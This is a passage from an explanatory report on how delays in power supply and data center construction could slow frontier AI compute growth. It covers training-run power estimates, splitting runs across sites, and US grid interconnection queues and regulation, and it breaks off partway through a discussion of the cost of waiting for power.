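# How Delays in Power and Data Center Construction Affect AI Timelines

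## What must be built before a frontier model can be trained

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies train and run them in data centers that house specialized chips and draw very large amounts of electricity. A large data center needs land, permits, power, cooling, equipment and a few thousand construction workers, and any of these can be delayed.

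An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. A related forecast, takeoff speed, is how quickly AI would go from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Both depend heavily on computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A forecaster who extends that trend assumes that data centers will be finished on time. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, so the delays that could matter are mostly there.

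### Electricity, buildings and chips

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. The power of large data centers is measured in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Seattle uses around 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which is an average draw of about 1 GW over the year's 8,760 hours. Construction delays mostly concern power, because the wires and generators have to handle the site's highest load.

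A data center can get electricity through a grid connection or from on-site power, and many use both. A grid connection involves the studies, agreements and construction work that let a site draw from the public grid. On-site power comes from generators at the data center that supply it directly. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for OpenAI, was to start with on-site gas generators and then connect to the grid to scale up.

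Only part of this electricity, called IT power, reaches the computers, and the rest goes to cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI counts 15.7 GW of IT power across the 99 sites in its data center database, against 20.4 GW of total site power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes total power of 1.2 times IT power for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 times for others, unless there is evidence for another figure. So "a 1 GW data center" may hold 1 GW of computers or only about 700 MW, depending on whether the company is quoting IT power or total power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

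Chips turn the power into compute. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak performance. One H100 can do about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google campus in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 and should have 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. Its compute would grow 4.5-fold while its power grows 1.7-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

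The number of megawatts delayed is only a rough guide to how much computing power is lost. A data center that opens a year late may well have better chips than its owner first planned, unless the owner has already bought the older chips.

### Experiments, training and customers

A frontier training run trains a model at or near the largest scale any company has attempted. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky) puts recent ones at around 10^26 arithmetic operations. The final run, which produces the released model, accounts for a surprisingly small share of spending on research and development compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales,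 synthetic data and basic research. The final runs' share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. These shares of spending probably understate the final runs' share of calculations, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

Research compute is the computing a company spends on experiments, automated researchers and training. The rest goes to serving customers, which the industry calls inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between the two. The automated part of research is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month.

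A developer short of compute can protect its big training run, at least for a while, by running fewer experiments or rationing customers' access. But researchers need experiments to find better methods, and customers help pay for the next data center. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, citing the company's share prospectus, reports that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute.

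### From compute to capability

More training compute generally produces a more capable model. Better algorithms and data also help, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from these software improvements. If this year's methods are ten times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10^26 operations is equivalent to 10^27 operations with last year's methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives ten times a year as its best guess for the rate of software improvement, with an 80% range from 2 to 50 times, but acknowledges that the evidence is poor.

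At face value, that guess makes software a bigger source of progress than the fivefold annual growth in training compute, so a year without new data centers would leave much of the progress intact. But some software gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of software progress works like this, a developer that couldn't scale up would also miss some of the software gains. Epoch AI calls the argument suggestive and the data behind it shaky.

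A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes human experts. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compared those times with how often AI agents succeeded. They then fitted a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. METR, the evaluation group behind the paper, keeps a running list called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

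On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The two-hour figure does not mean it can do any two-hour job, or work alone for two hours. Since May 2026, METR has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### The stages of a site

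A data center passes through roughly five stages, and outsiders can check different things at each.

| Stage | What has happened | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company has described a site, usually with a size and a date | Press releases, statements to investors |
| Permitted | Authorities have approved the building and its generators | Public permit files, which often give the number and size of backup generators |
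| Under construction | Crews have cleared land and started on the buildings | Satellite images of bare ground, then roofs, then cooling units |
| Energized | Electricity reaches the buildings | Substations or turbines in place, utilities' statements |
| Running chips | The chips are in their racks, cooled, networked and working | Thermal images from drones, company disclosures |

The order of these stages is not strict. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, may have installed gas turbines before it had permits for them. Different parts of a campus can also be at different stages. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site to open its first phase in March 2026 and its last in September 2027, and noted that companies' announcements often leave out such phases. A headline figure for a campus may describe its final phase, which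 may come years after the first chips switch on.

A press release is weak evidence that a data center will be built, because it commits the developer to little. Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants, labels projects "announced" when they have not yet taken concrete steps such as applying for permits, and many data centers are at that same stage. Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, tracked 190 GW of large data centers announced since 2024. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW of that for 2026, and about 5 GW was under construction. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) adds that a quarter of the 140 projects due that year had not disclosed how they would get power. How many of them count as late is disputed, and SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, regards most of the capacity flagged for possible delay as speculative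 from the start. Even well-documented plans can shrink, as when the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

Permits are better evidence, though they also go out of date. Satellite images are better still, but they have limits too. Epoch AI infers a site's IT power from the size and number of its cooling units, and thinks its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

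A finished data center building cannot train a model until its servers and networking are installed, and that equipment accounts for most of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion, of which $12 billion, or about a third, goes on land, buildings and utility works and $26 billion on servers and networking.

Lead time is the time between ordering or starting something and having it in use. Epoch AI puts it at a little over two years for a gigawatt-scale data center. Slippage is how much later than the company promised a given capacity starts working. A project with a long lead time can have no slippage if its owner planned for the wait.

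### When a late building changes a timeline

A delayed data center affects AI timelines only if it reduces the compute that a leading developer can use and that reduction delays advances in capability. News coverage of these delays rarely addresses either condition.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing hardware they use, so when one site is late they may be able to rent elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic even signed deals with SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with it, for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. But Forlini also notes the prospectus's warning that suppliers who are also rivals could put their own needs first.

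The building may also never have been the binding constraint, which is the input whose shortage limits total compute. If chips are scarcer than powered buildings, a building can open six months late without leaving any chips idle. But if powered buildings are scarcer, someone loses the compute that the building would have provided during those six months.

How a construction delay affects AI capabilities depends partly on where the developer cuts compute. It might take the whole cut from the compute that serves customers and leave research intact, or make up the difference with better software. But it might also cut the experiments that would have produced better software, and the effect on capabilities would then take longer to appear and be harder to trace to the delay.

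A delay can be a one-off lag or a growth slowdown, and the kind of delay matters as much as its length. In a one-off lag, compute follows the planned path but stays a fixed time behind it. This happens if, for example, every data center a developer plans opens six months late. In a growth slowdown, compute falls further behind each year. If a developer planned to quadruple its compute every year but only doubles it, it needs two years to reach the level planned for the first year and four years to reach the level planned for the second, so the delay grows from one year to two. Over a long forecast, even a mild growth slowdown can set compute back further than a severe one-off lag.

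According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales surged in 2023 after ChatGPT's release, so the slower growth since then is not by itself evidence of a shortage of data center buildings.

People who follow the buildout tend towards one of two simple views, either that infrastructure will hold AI back for years or that companies can spend their way past every obstacle. On the first view, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition as limits that are starting to take effect. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists energy among the bottlenecks that could plausibly slow progress or cause it to plateau before 2030, though it considers continued or much faster progress plausible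 too. On the second view, as Ostrovsky argues, energy costs little compared with hardware, so companies willing to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power as well. If necessary, they can install their own gas turbines, as xAI did when it brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days.

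## Estimating how much power a training run needs

xAI installed 140 MW in 122 days, which is about what a frontier training run needed at the start of 2025. Later runs need more, and how much more determines whether a slow grid connection limits training or is only an inconvenience. A rough estimate of a run's power needs requires only a few inputs, most of them public.

### The power equation

Training compute is a count of arithmetic steps, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Dividing that count by the length of the run gives the speed at which the chips have to work. Dividing the speed by the work they do per watt gives the power:

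IT power = total FLOP ÷ (run length in seconds × utilization × peak FLOP per second per watt)

Multiplying by the overhead factor of 1.2 to 1.4 gives the power of the whole site.

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, puts typical utilization at 30–40%. Work per watt has to be calculated for a whole server, because the other equipment in it roughly doubles the power needed for each AI chip. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at 700 watts, so it needs about 1,400 watts including its share of that equipment. It can do about 1,000 trillion operations (FLOP) a second in the 16-bit number format that most developers still used in 2025, or about 7 × 10^11 FLOP per second per watt.

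Take a run of 10^28 FLOP, about 25 times the compute of xAI's Grok 3. If the largest run grows 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3's release in February 2025, it gets there in the spring of 2027. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilization, H100 servers would need:

10^28 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.35 × 7 × 10^11) ≈ 4.7 × 10^9 watts

That is 4.7 GW of IT power, or 5.7–6.6 GW with overhead, far more than any existing data center has.

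Current chips need much less power. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s with 1,246 MW, and that Stargate Abilene has the computing power of 1.019 million H100s with 824 MW. Both come to a little over 800 watts per H100-equivalent. An H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second in the newer 8-bit format, so this is roughly 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per second per watt. The specifications of Nvidia's GB200 racks give about the same figure. With current chips, the example run needs 1.4 GW of IT power, or 1.7–1.9 GW with overhead.

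That 3.4-fold saving is the product of a factor of 2 from the number format and a factor of 1.7 from better hardware. A developer may not get the full factor of 2 in practice, because lower precision can hurt training or reduce utilization.

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the 1.4 GW case.

| Input | Range | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | One year behind or ahead of the 4.2-fold trend | 0.3–5.8 GW |
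| Work per watt | Current chips in 8-bit, or H100s in 16-bit | 1.4–4.7 GW |
| Run length | 180 days, or 90 days | 0.8–1.5 GW |
| Utilization | 40%, or 30% | 1.2–1.6 GW |

The size of the run affects the power estimate most, and it is also the input that outsiders know least about. For a given size, the choice of chip and number format matters more than everything else in the table. A claim that a future model "needs 5 GW" means little unless it specifies the size of the run, the chip, and the number format.

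Grok 3 provides a check on the method. For a training run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP over around 120 days on H100s at 16-bit precision, the equation gives roughly 160 MW before overhead, and EPRI puts the data center's peak capacity at around 150 MW. This check is weak because analysts often estimate a model's compute from the same chip counts and run lengths.

### Forecasts for 2030

The same equation also applies to growth rates. If compute grows fourfold a year while runs get 26% longer and chips 40% more efficient, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold. This is close to the 2.2-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured directly for frontier training.

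EPRI and Epoch AI's August 2025 forecast assumed that compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year (interval 3.6 to 4.9) and that efficiency would improve by 33–52% a year. The lower efficiency figure is the average of two historical trends, and the higher one adds a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training over five years. The forecast also lowered the growth in run length to 10–20% a year. Random draws from these ranges gave power growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, with a central estimate of 2.6. The largest run needed around 100 MW in early 2025 and would need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

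Over five years, the difference between 2.2 and 2.9 compounds to a factor of four, which is the full width of the 2030 range. The switch to 8-bit is also a one-time gain, so a developer that has already switched will need more power for its next increase in compute than the higher efficiency figure implies.

The forecast rises faster than the historical trend mainly because of its assumption about run length. Among frontier models, run length has grown by around 50% a year since 2018. GPT-4 reportedly took 90–100 days and Grok 3 perhaps 120, while the longest disclosed run among recent large models, for Falcon-180B, took 180. Even at 26% annual growth, run length would rise from 100 days to 400 within six years. EPRI cites a 2022 calculation by Sevilla and colleagues that no run should last longer than 14–15 months, because a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and finish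 on the same day with a better model. Competition probably sets a much lower limit, since the leading developers release new models every few months.

But developers might not respond to this limit by buying more power. They might accept slower growth in compute, as EPRI acknowledges, in which case the forecast is too high. A developer short of power could also train for longer than it would like. With half the planned power, a 100-day run takes 200 days, so the model arrives about three months late but with the same training compute.

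The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives 4–16 GW for the largest runs in 2030. Because the range is identical, it is probably the same estimate and shouldn't count as independent support. The January 2025 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, gave 1–5 GW. The top of the range more than tripled in a year, although both editions put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year or slightly faster.

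Sources disagree about whether anyone could supply this much power. According to the 2026 edition, American efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centers across regions are probably enough to support runs of around 10 GW. EPRI did not model supply in detail and says it is unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030, even if spread across several locations. The two disagree less about the bottom of the range, and Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling had already concluded that a run of over 5 GW was possible by 2030.

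### The largest sites today

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on November 6, ranked Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, first at 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2 was second at 946 MW, the same figure as in September. Epoch AI has since raised its database figure for Colossus 2 to the 1,246 MW used above, which makes it the largest again.

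EPRI's forecast counts total site power, so the comparison should include overhead as well as IT power. With a typical overhead factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 needs about 1.7 GW. The largest run in 2030 would therefore need roughly two to ten times as much power as the largest site has now.

The largest sites look big enough for present needs. In EPRI's central forecast, the largest training run would draw about 0.6 GW in late 2026, around a third of Colossus 2's power capacity. Using 8-bit precision at 35% utilization, Colossus 2 could finish the example 10^28 FLOP run in about 112 days. SpaceXAI would have to devote the whole site to the run, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor among the site's users.

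According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (about 2.3-fold growth a year), which is within EPRI's range. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), which is still slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. Lengthening runs by 26% a year would cover most of the difference, but if run length stops growing, developers will need higher utilization, lower precision or more than one site.

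Known plans also fall short of the trend in power. If the record keeps doubling every 10 months from 1,246 MW, it will pass 4 GW by mid-2028. The largest site that Epoch AI projects for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Epoch AI only includes sites where construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, but a gigawatt-scale site begun now would probably not be ready by mid-2028.

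### Splitting a run across several sites

A training run that needs 10 GW can draw its power from several smaller sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside an existing gas plant with roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites. The run would use 5 × 10^28 FLOP and take about 100 days.

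Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of every batch of training data. It uses that share to calculate a gradient, which specifies how each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then all make the same update so the copies stay identical.

The gradient contains a value for every parameter, so for the 72-trillion-parameter model in the example, at 16 bits per value, about 1.1 million gigabits have to pass between neighboring sites at every update. Distance matters less than the amount of data, since light travels the whole length of fiber in about 24 milliseconds.

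The run makes 1.8 million updates, about one every 4.8 seconds. A link of 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable, completes each exchange in about 0.22 seconds. Even if every chip stood idle during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, compared with about $90 billion to build the data centers. The estimate covers fiber and switches but leaves out the optical transceivers that long links need, so the actual cost would be higher. Even at ten times the estimate, the network would cost less than 5% of the construction budget.

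These results depend heavily on the batch size. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens (pieces of words), extrapolated from published research on how large a useful batch can be. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the sites would have to exchange gradients after every 0.27 seconds of computing. If each exchange took 0.22 seconds, the run would take about 80% longer, unless the chips could keep computing during the exchange.

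Sites can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains alone for a number of steps and then shares how its copy of the model has changed. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version in which the sites don't wait for each other. This version splits the model into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so every fragment gets an update once every 24 steps. A central program merges the updates that have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data.

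*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for conventional training. In real training, its average benchmark accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for the conventional method.

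The method could also reduce the effect of a delay in data center construction. Douillard, Rush and colleagues added chips partway through training a small model to simulate computing capacity that varies over time. Doubling the chips for half of the computation cut training time by 25%, with no clear loss of quality. A data center that opens partway through a run could join in the same way, even with a different generation of chips.

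These experiments were much smaller than a frontier training run. The paper's largest experiment trained 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Grok 3 used more than 10,000 times as much. The team reports that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow, but they tested this only up to 9 billion parameters. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated long-distance fiber links and found that updates could shrink from 16 bits per value to between 1 and 5. Those models were even smaller, and Reddy leaves open how much precision a language model needs late in training.

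Companies have split much larger runs, mostly over shorter distances or with few published details. Google trained its Gemini 1.5 models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area, and EPRI notes reports of Google clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes "a network of sites supporting that one job", but this is the company's description of its own product and includes no measured training result. So splitting a frontier run within a region is established practice, and splitting one across half a continent is plausible but has less public evidence.

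The distance between sites also determines which shortage a developer can avoid. Two campuses 20 miles apart have separate connections but may depend on the same utility and power lines. Sites in different grid regions avoid this shared dependence but require longer fiber routes and permits from more authorities. In either case, the developer needs the same total amount of power.

Splitting a run across sites makes it less vulnerable to a delay at any one of them. If one of 23 equal sites is late, the run loses about 4% of its compute, and the others can make that up by running four or five days longer. But more sites mean more equipment that can fail and more complicated software. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, and to spread out for clusters of more than 10 GW.

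### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

All of this concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of existing text and other data. Developers now also use reinforcement learning heavily. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to success. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as having changed from a single job to a range of workloads with different requirements.

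Most of the work in reinforcement learning can consist of generating attempts, called rollouts. Many copies of the model work on different tasks, and a copy in Texas doesn't need to exchange data with a copy in Ohio. Each copy sends back its attempts and their scores. An attempt 100,000 words long takes up less than a megabyte, whereas a single gradient for the 72-trillion-parameter model takes up about 144 million megabytes.

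The copies need new parameters from time to time, and a full set is as large as the gradient. But the transfer goes one way and can run while the copies keep working. A link of 1,000 gigabits a second, 6,000 times slower than the one in Epoch AI's pretraining design, could deliver a full set in about 19 minutes. The link can't be too slow, because copies using parameters that are too out of date produce attempts that are less useful for training the current model.

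The step that turns scored attempts into a model update still needs tightly connected chips, but a developer can keep that step on one campus and generate the attempts wherever it has power. Synthetic data (training material written by a model) can also be generated across many sites, because that work doesn't need tightly connected chips either. Epoch AI expects generating attempts and synthetic data to use much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster, and treats its all-pretraining example as a worst case. The largest single site can be smaller if more of a run's compute goes to this work.

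## Getting electricity to a site

Most developers would like to power their data centers from the public grid, which is usually cheaper and more reliable than a private supply. But a gigawatt-scale data center takes a little over two years to build, and getting a grid connection often takes longer.

### From application to first power

Engineers call a customer's demand for electricity a load. The developer of a large load first applies to the local utility, which owns the nearby wires, requesting a number of megawatts by a certain date. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator is also involved because it runs the high-voltage network across many utilities' territories. PJM, the largest, covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describes PJM's process in its *Order Instituting Proceeding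 Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). An existing PJM customer, such as a local utility, tells PJM about the new load and amends its agreement, while a new customer has to request transmission service.

The next step is the load study, in which engineers add the site to a computer model of the network at its busiest hours and look for lines and transformers it would overload. Data centers need extra study because thousands of chips can change their power use together within milliseconds. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in part of the central United States, requires up to three more studies for very large loads than for ordinary ones.

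If the study finds overloads, the engineers work out which network upgrades would fix them, such as new lines or bigger transformers, sometimes many miles from the site. The developer sees the estimated cost and decides whether to go ahead. If it signs an agreement, the companies that own the transmission network design the upgrades, order equipment and start building. This stage is often the slowest. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) cites a survey in which power plant developers named transmission construction as the top cause of delays.

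The campus also needs a substation, where transformers lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the campus can use. The utility builds the line to the site, and either the utility or the developer builds the substation. Even after the substation is finished, the campus may be unable to draw much power if a grid upgrade 50 miles away is late.

Finally, the operator approves the site to draw power. In SPP, a large load must let the operator disconnect it remotely and must not change its demand by more than 20 MW a minute. At that rate, a 1 GW campus needs 50 minutes to go from idle to full power. A crashed training run would break the limit within seconds unless batteries or other equipment absorbed the change. An approved site may not be running its chips yet. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, lists approved sites that are not yet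 operating as a separate category in its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026).

Good data on how long this takes for data centers is scarce. Waits are much better documented for power plants, which also apply to connect to the grid. Plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years from request to operation, according to Berkeley Lab figures in Osmonbekov (2026), *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. In 2005 the median was under 20 months.

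*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long data centers wait for a grid connection from how long power plants waited between 2018 and 2023. The median wait ranges from 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the region. New England is the fastest, Texas and Georgia take about three years, and New York takes longer. Works in Progress describes PJM's queue as the slowest in the country. Data centers could wait more or less time than these figures suggest, because they strain the grid differently from power plants.

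In Texas, a developer that applied for a power connection on the day it broke ground would have a finished building almost a year before it had power. In the slowest regions, the gap would be nearly three years. Developers can narrow it by applying long before they start to build, which is one reason so many apply for sites they may never use.

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that strained grids could put around 20% of planned data center projects worldwide at risk of delay. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50–60% of US projects would take longer than the one to two years companies hope for. That target may never have been realistic, so the two figures measure different things.

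### Generation, transmission and local equipment

A utility that can't serve a data center may be short of generation, transmission or local equipment. These shortages have different remedies, though news reports often call them all a power shortage.

A generation shortage means there are too few power plants to meet demand at the busiest hours. PJM has this problem. It expects its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30 GW of that, and in 2025 it couldn't buy enough future generating capacity to cover its forecast. The shortage is mostly confined to peak hours. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity sat unused for half of 2024. Works in Progress can therefore argue that America has enough electricity for its data centers while also reporting that grid operators are running short of capacity.

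In a transmission shortage, the power plants exist but the lines can't carry their output to the site. New plants don't help if their electricity has to cross the same congested lines. Operators then have to run more expensive plants closer to the demand. This congestion cost American customers $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

Local equipment means the transformers, circuit breakers and other hardware that connect one site to the grid. Newkirk and colleagues report that grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have multi-year backlogs, and that the special steel used in transformers is also scarce. Some developers order this equipment before they have a connection agreement, at the risk of paying for a transformer they have no place to install.

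xAI's first Memphis data center had a problem with delivery. In 2024 it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company eventually installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site while it waited for transmission upgrades. Those turbines would have helped with a generation shortage too. They would have done nothing for a data center that lacked transformers of its own.

### Requests for almost five times the Texas peak

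In April 2026, ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, told a Texas Senate committee that ERCOT had received requests to connect about 410 GW of large loads, about 87% of it for data centers. Peak demand on ERCOT's grid has never exceeded 85.5 GW, the record set in August 2023 (Vegas, 2026, *ERCOT Update*). By August 2026, the requests had grown to an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*).

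Developers can't build most of this. Data centers account for about 357 GW of the April figure, more than 17 times the total site power of the 99 large data centers in Epoch AI's database. That is also more than three times the 100 GW that Epoch AI and EPRI projected for all AI computing worldwide in 2030. Even ERCOT says the demand forecasts it produces from these requests are wrong, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026).

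Applying for a grid connection has been cheap, and an early place in the queue is valuable, so it makes sense for a developer to apply before it has a customer. A developer that wants one data center might also apply in five places and build wherever it gets power first. Both practices lengthen the queues, which gives developers more reason to apply early and in several places. Power plant developers behave similarly, and have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have submitted since 2000.

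A request for power can delay other data centers even if its own is never built. Until 2026, ERCOT studied large loads one at a time and didn't reserve capacity for projects it had already studied. For example, if one developer had an approved study for 500 MW and a second then applied for 1 GW on the same part of the network, the first study became out of date and ERCOT had to redo it. A third application could restart the process. Vegas warned in the presentation that this loop could add years.

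Texas has tried to filter the queue through Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that told the state's Public Utility Commission to set standards for large loads. The commission's draft rule, published in March 2026, requires a developer to show that it controls the site, disclose information about its project and put up $50,000 per megawatt. Only 20% is refundable at first, and none is after the developer signs the final connection agreement. From 2027, ERCOT's forecast of large loads will count only those with a signed agreement that meets the new standards.

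The deposit for a 1 GW site is $50 million. That should deter a speculator who has an option on land but no customer. But it is less than 0.2% of the cost of the finished data center, so a well-funded company could easily afford to pay deposits for several sites. The deposit will probably remove the weakest projects but leave a fair number of duplicates.

ERCOT has also replaced its one-at-a-time studies with batches, in which it will study all eligible projects together and reserve the capacity it gives them (ERCOT, 2026). Some projects with earlier approvals keep what they had. Others may get all they asked for, part of it, or a place in a later batch. Under the original timetable, developers in the first batch, called Batch Zero, had to submit their technical studies by July 10, 2026. In spring 2027 they would learn how much power they could have, and that fall they would see the final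 transmission plan. Even with no delays, the plan would come more than a year after the studies were due, and most construction of major upgrades would come after that.

On August 3, Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to ERCOT's grid until the state had audited the projects in the queue. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Some of that load would never have been built anyway, so 49.8 GW is a poor estimate of lost computing power. ERCOT aims to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). A pause of a few months would matter a lot to a project with its chips on order and its substation ready, but little to one waiting for a power line due in 2030.

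### Federal rules are still changing

ERCOT's grid is largely outside FERC's authority because it has few links to other states. Elsewhere, FERC regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate the utilities that sell power to most customers. A data center is a retail customer that can affect the transmission network across several states, so both FERC and the states can claim authority over its connection to the grid.

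In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to consider standard national procedures for connecting large loads. On June 18, 2026, FERC instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. It told PJM that a reasonable definition of a large load would be a new commercial or industrial site of at least 50 MW, connected at more than 69 kilovolts, without its own co-located generation. The orders cover how operators study these loads, who pays for upgrades, and what service to offer customers who can cut their demand. They also protect signed agreements, so developers who have one should not have to start again.

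PJM's case shows how divided authority makes reform difficult. PJM proposed cutting power to large loads that had not brought matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying that the power-cut provision intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on November 16. PJM now wants to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

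If FERC approves that plan in 2027, the first projects might finish their review in 2028 and would then need any upgrades it called for. Faster reviews also don't speed up the production of transformers. The reform could help considerably with connections around 2030 but can't do much for the data centers that developers hope to open in 2027 or 2028.

New kinds of electric service could help sooner. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that lets large loads draw power before the generation or network upgrades they need are ready, if they accept interruptions. The service lasts up to seven years, and Climate Solutions Law (2026) gives its start date as July 1.

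### What a month of waiting costs

Newkirk and colleagues' November 2026 study estimates the cost of delay. It compares ways to power a data center with 100,000 H100 chips and a peak demand of about 131 MW at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The options are the grid, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs that combine solar panels with batteries. For the private systems, the model works out hour by hour how much equipment the site would need to run at full power at least 99% of the time.

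The model first calculates the cost of each kilowatt-hour over the life of the system. On that measure the grid usually wins. It then adds the value of the computing that the developer forgoes while it waits for power:

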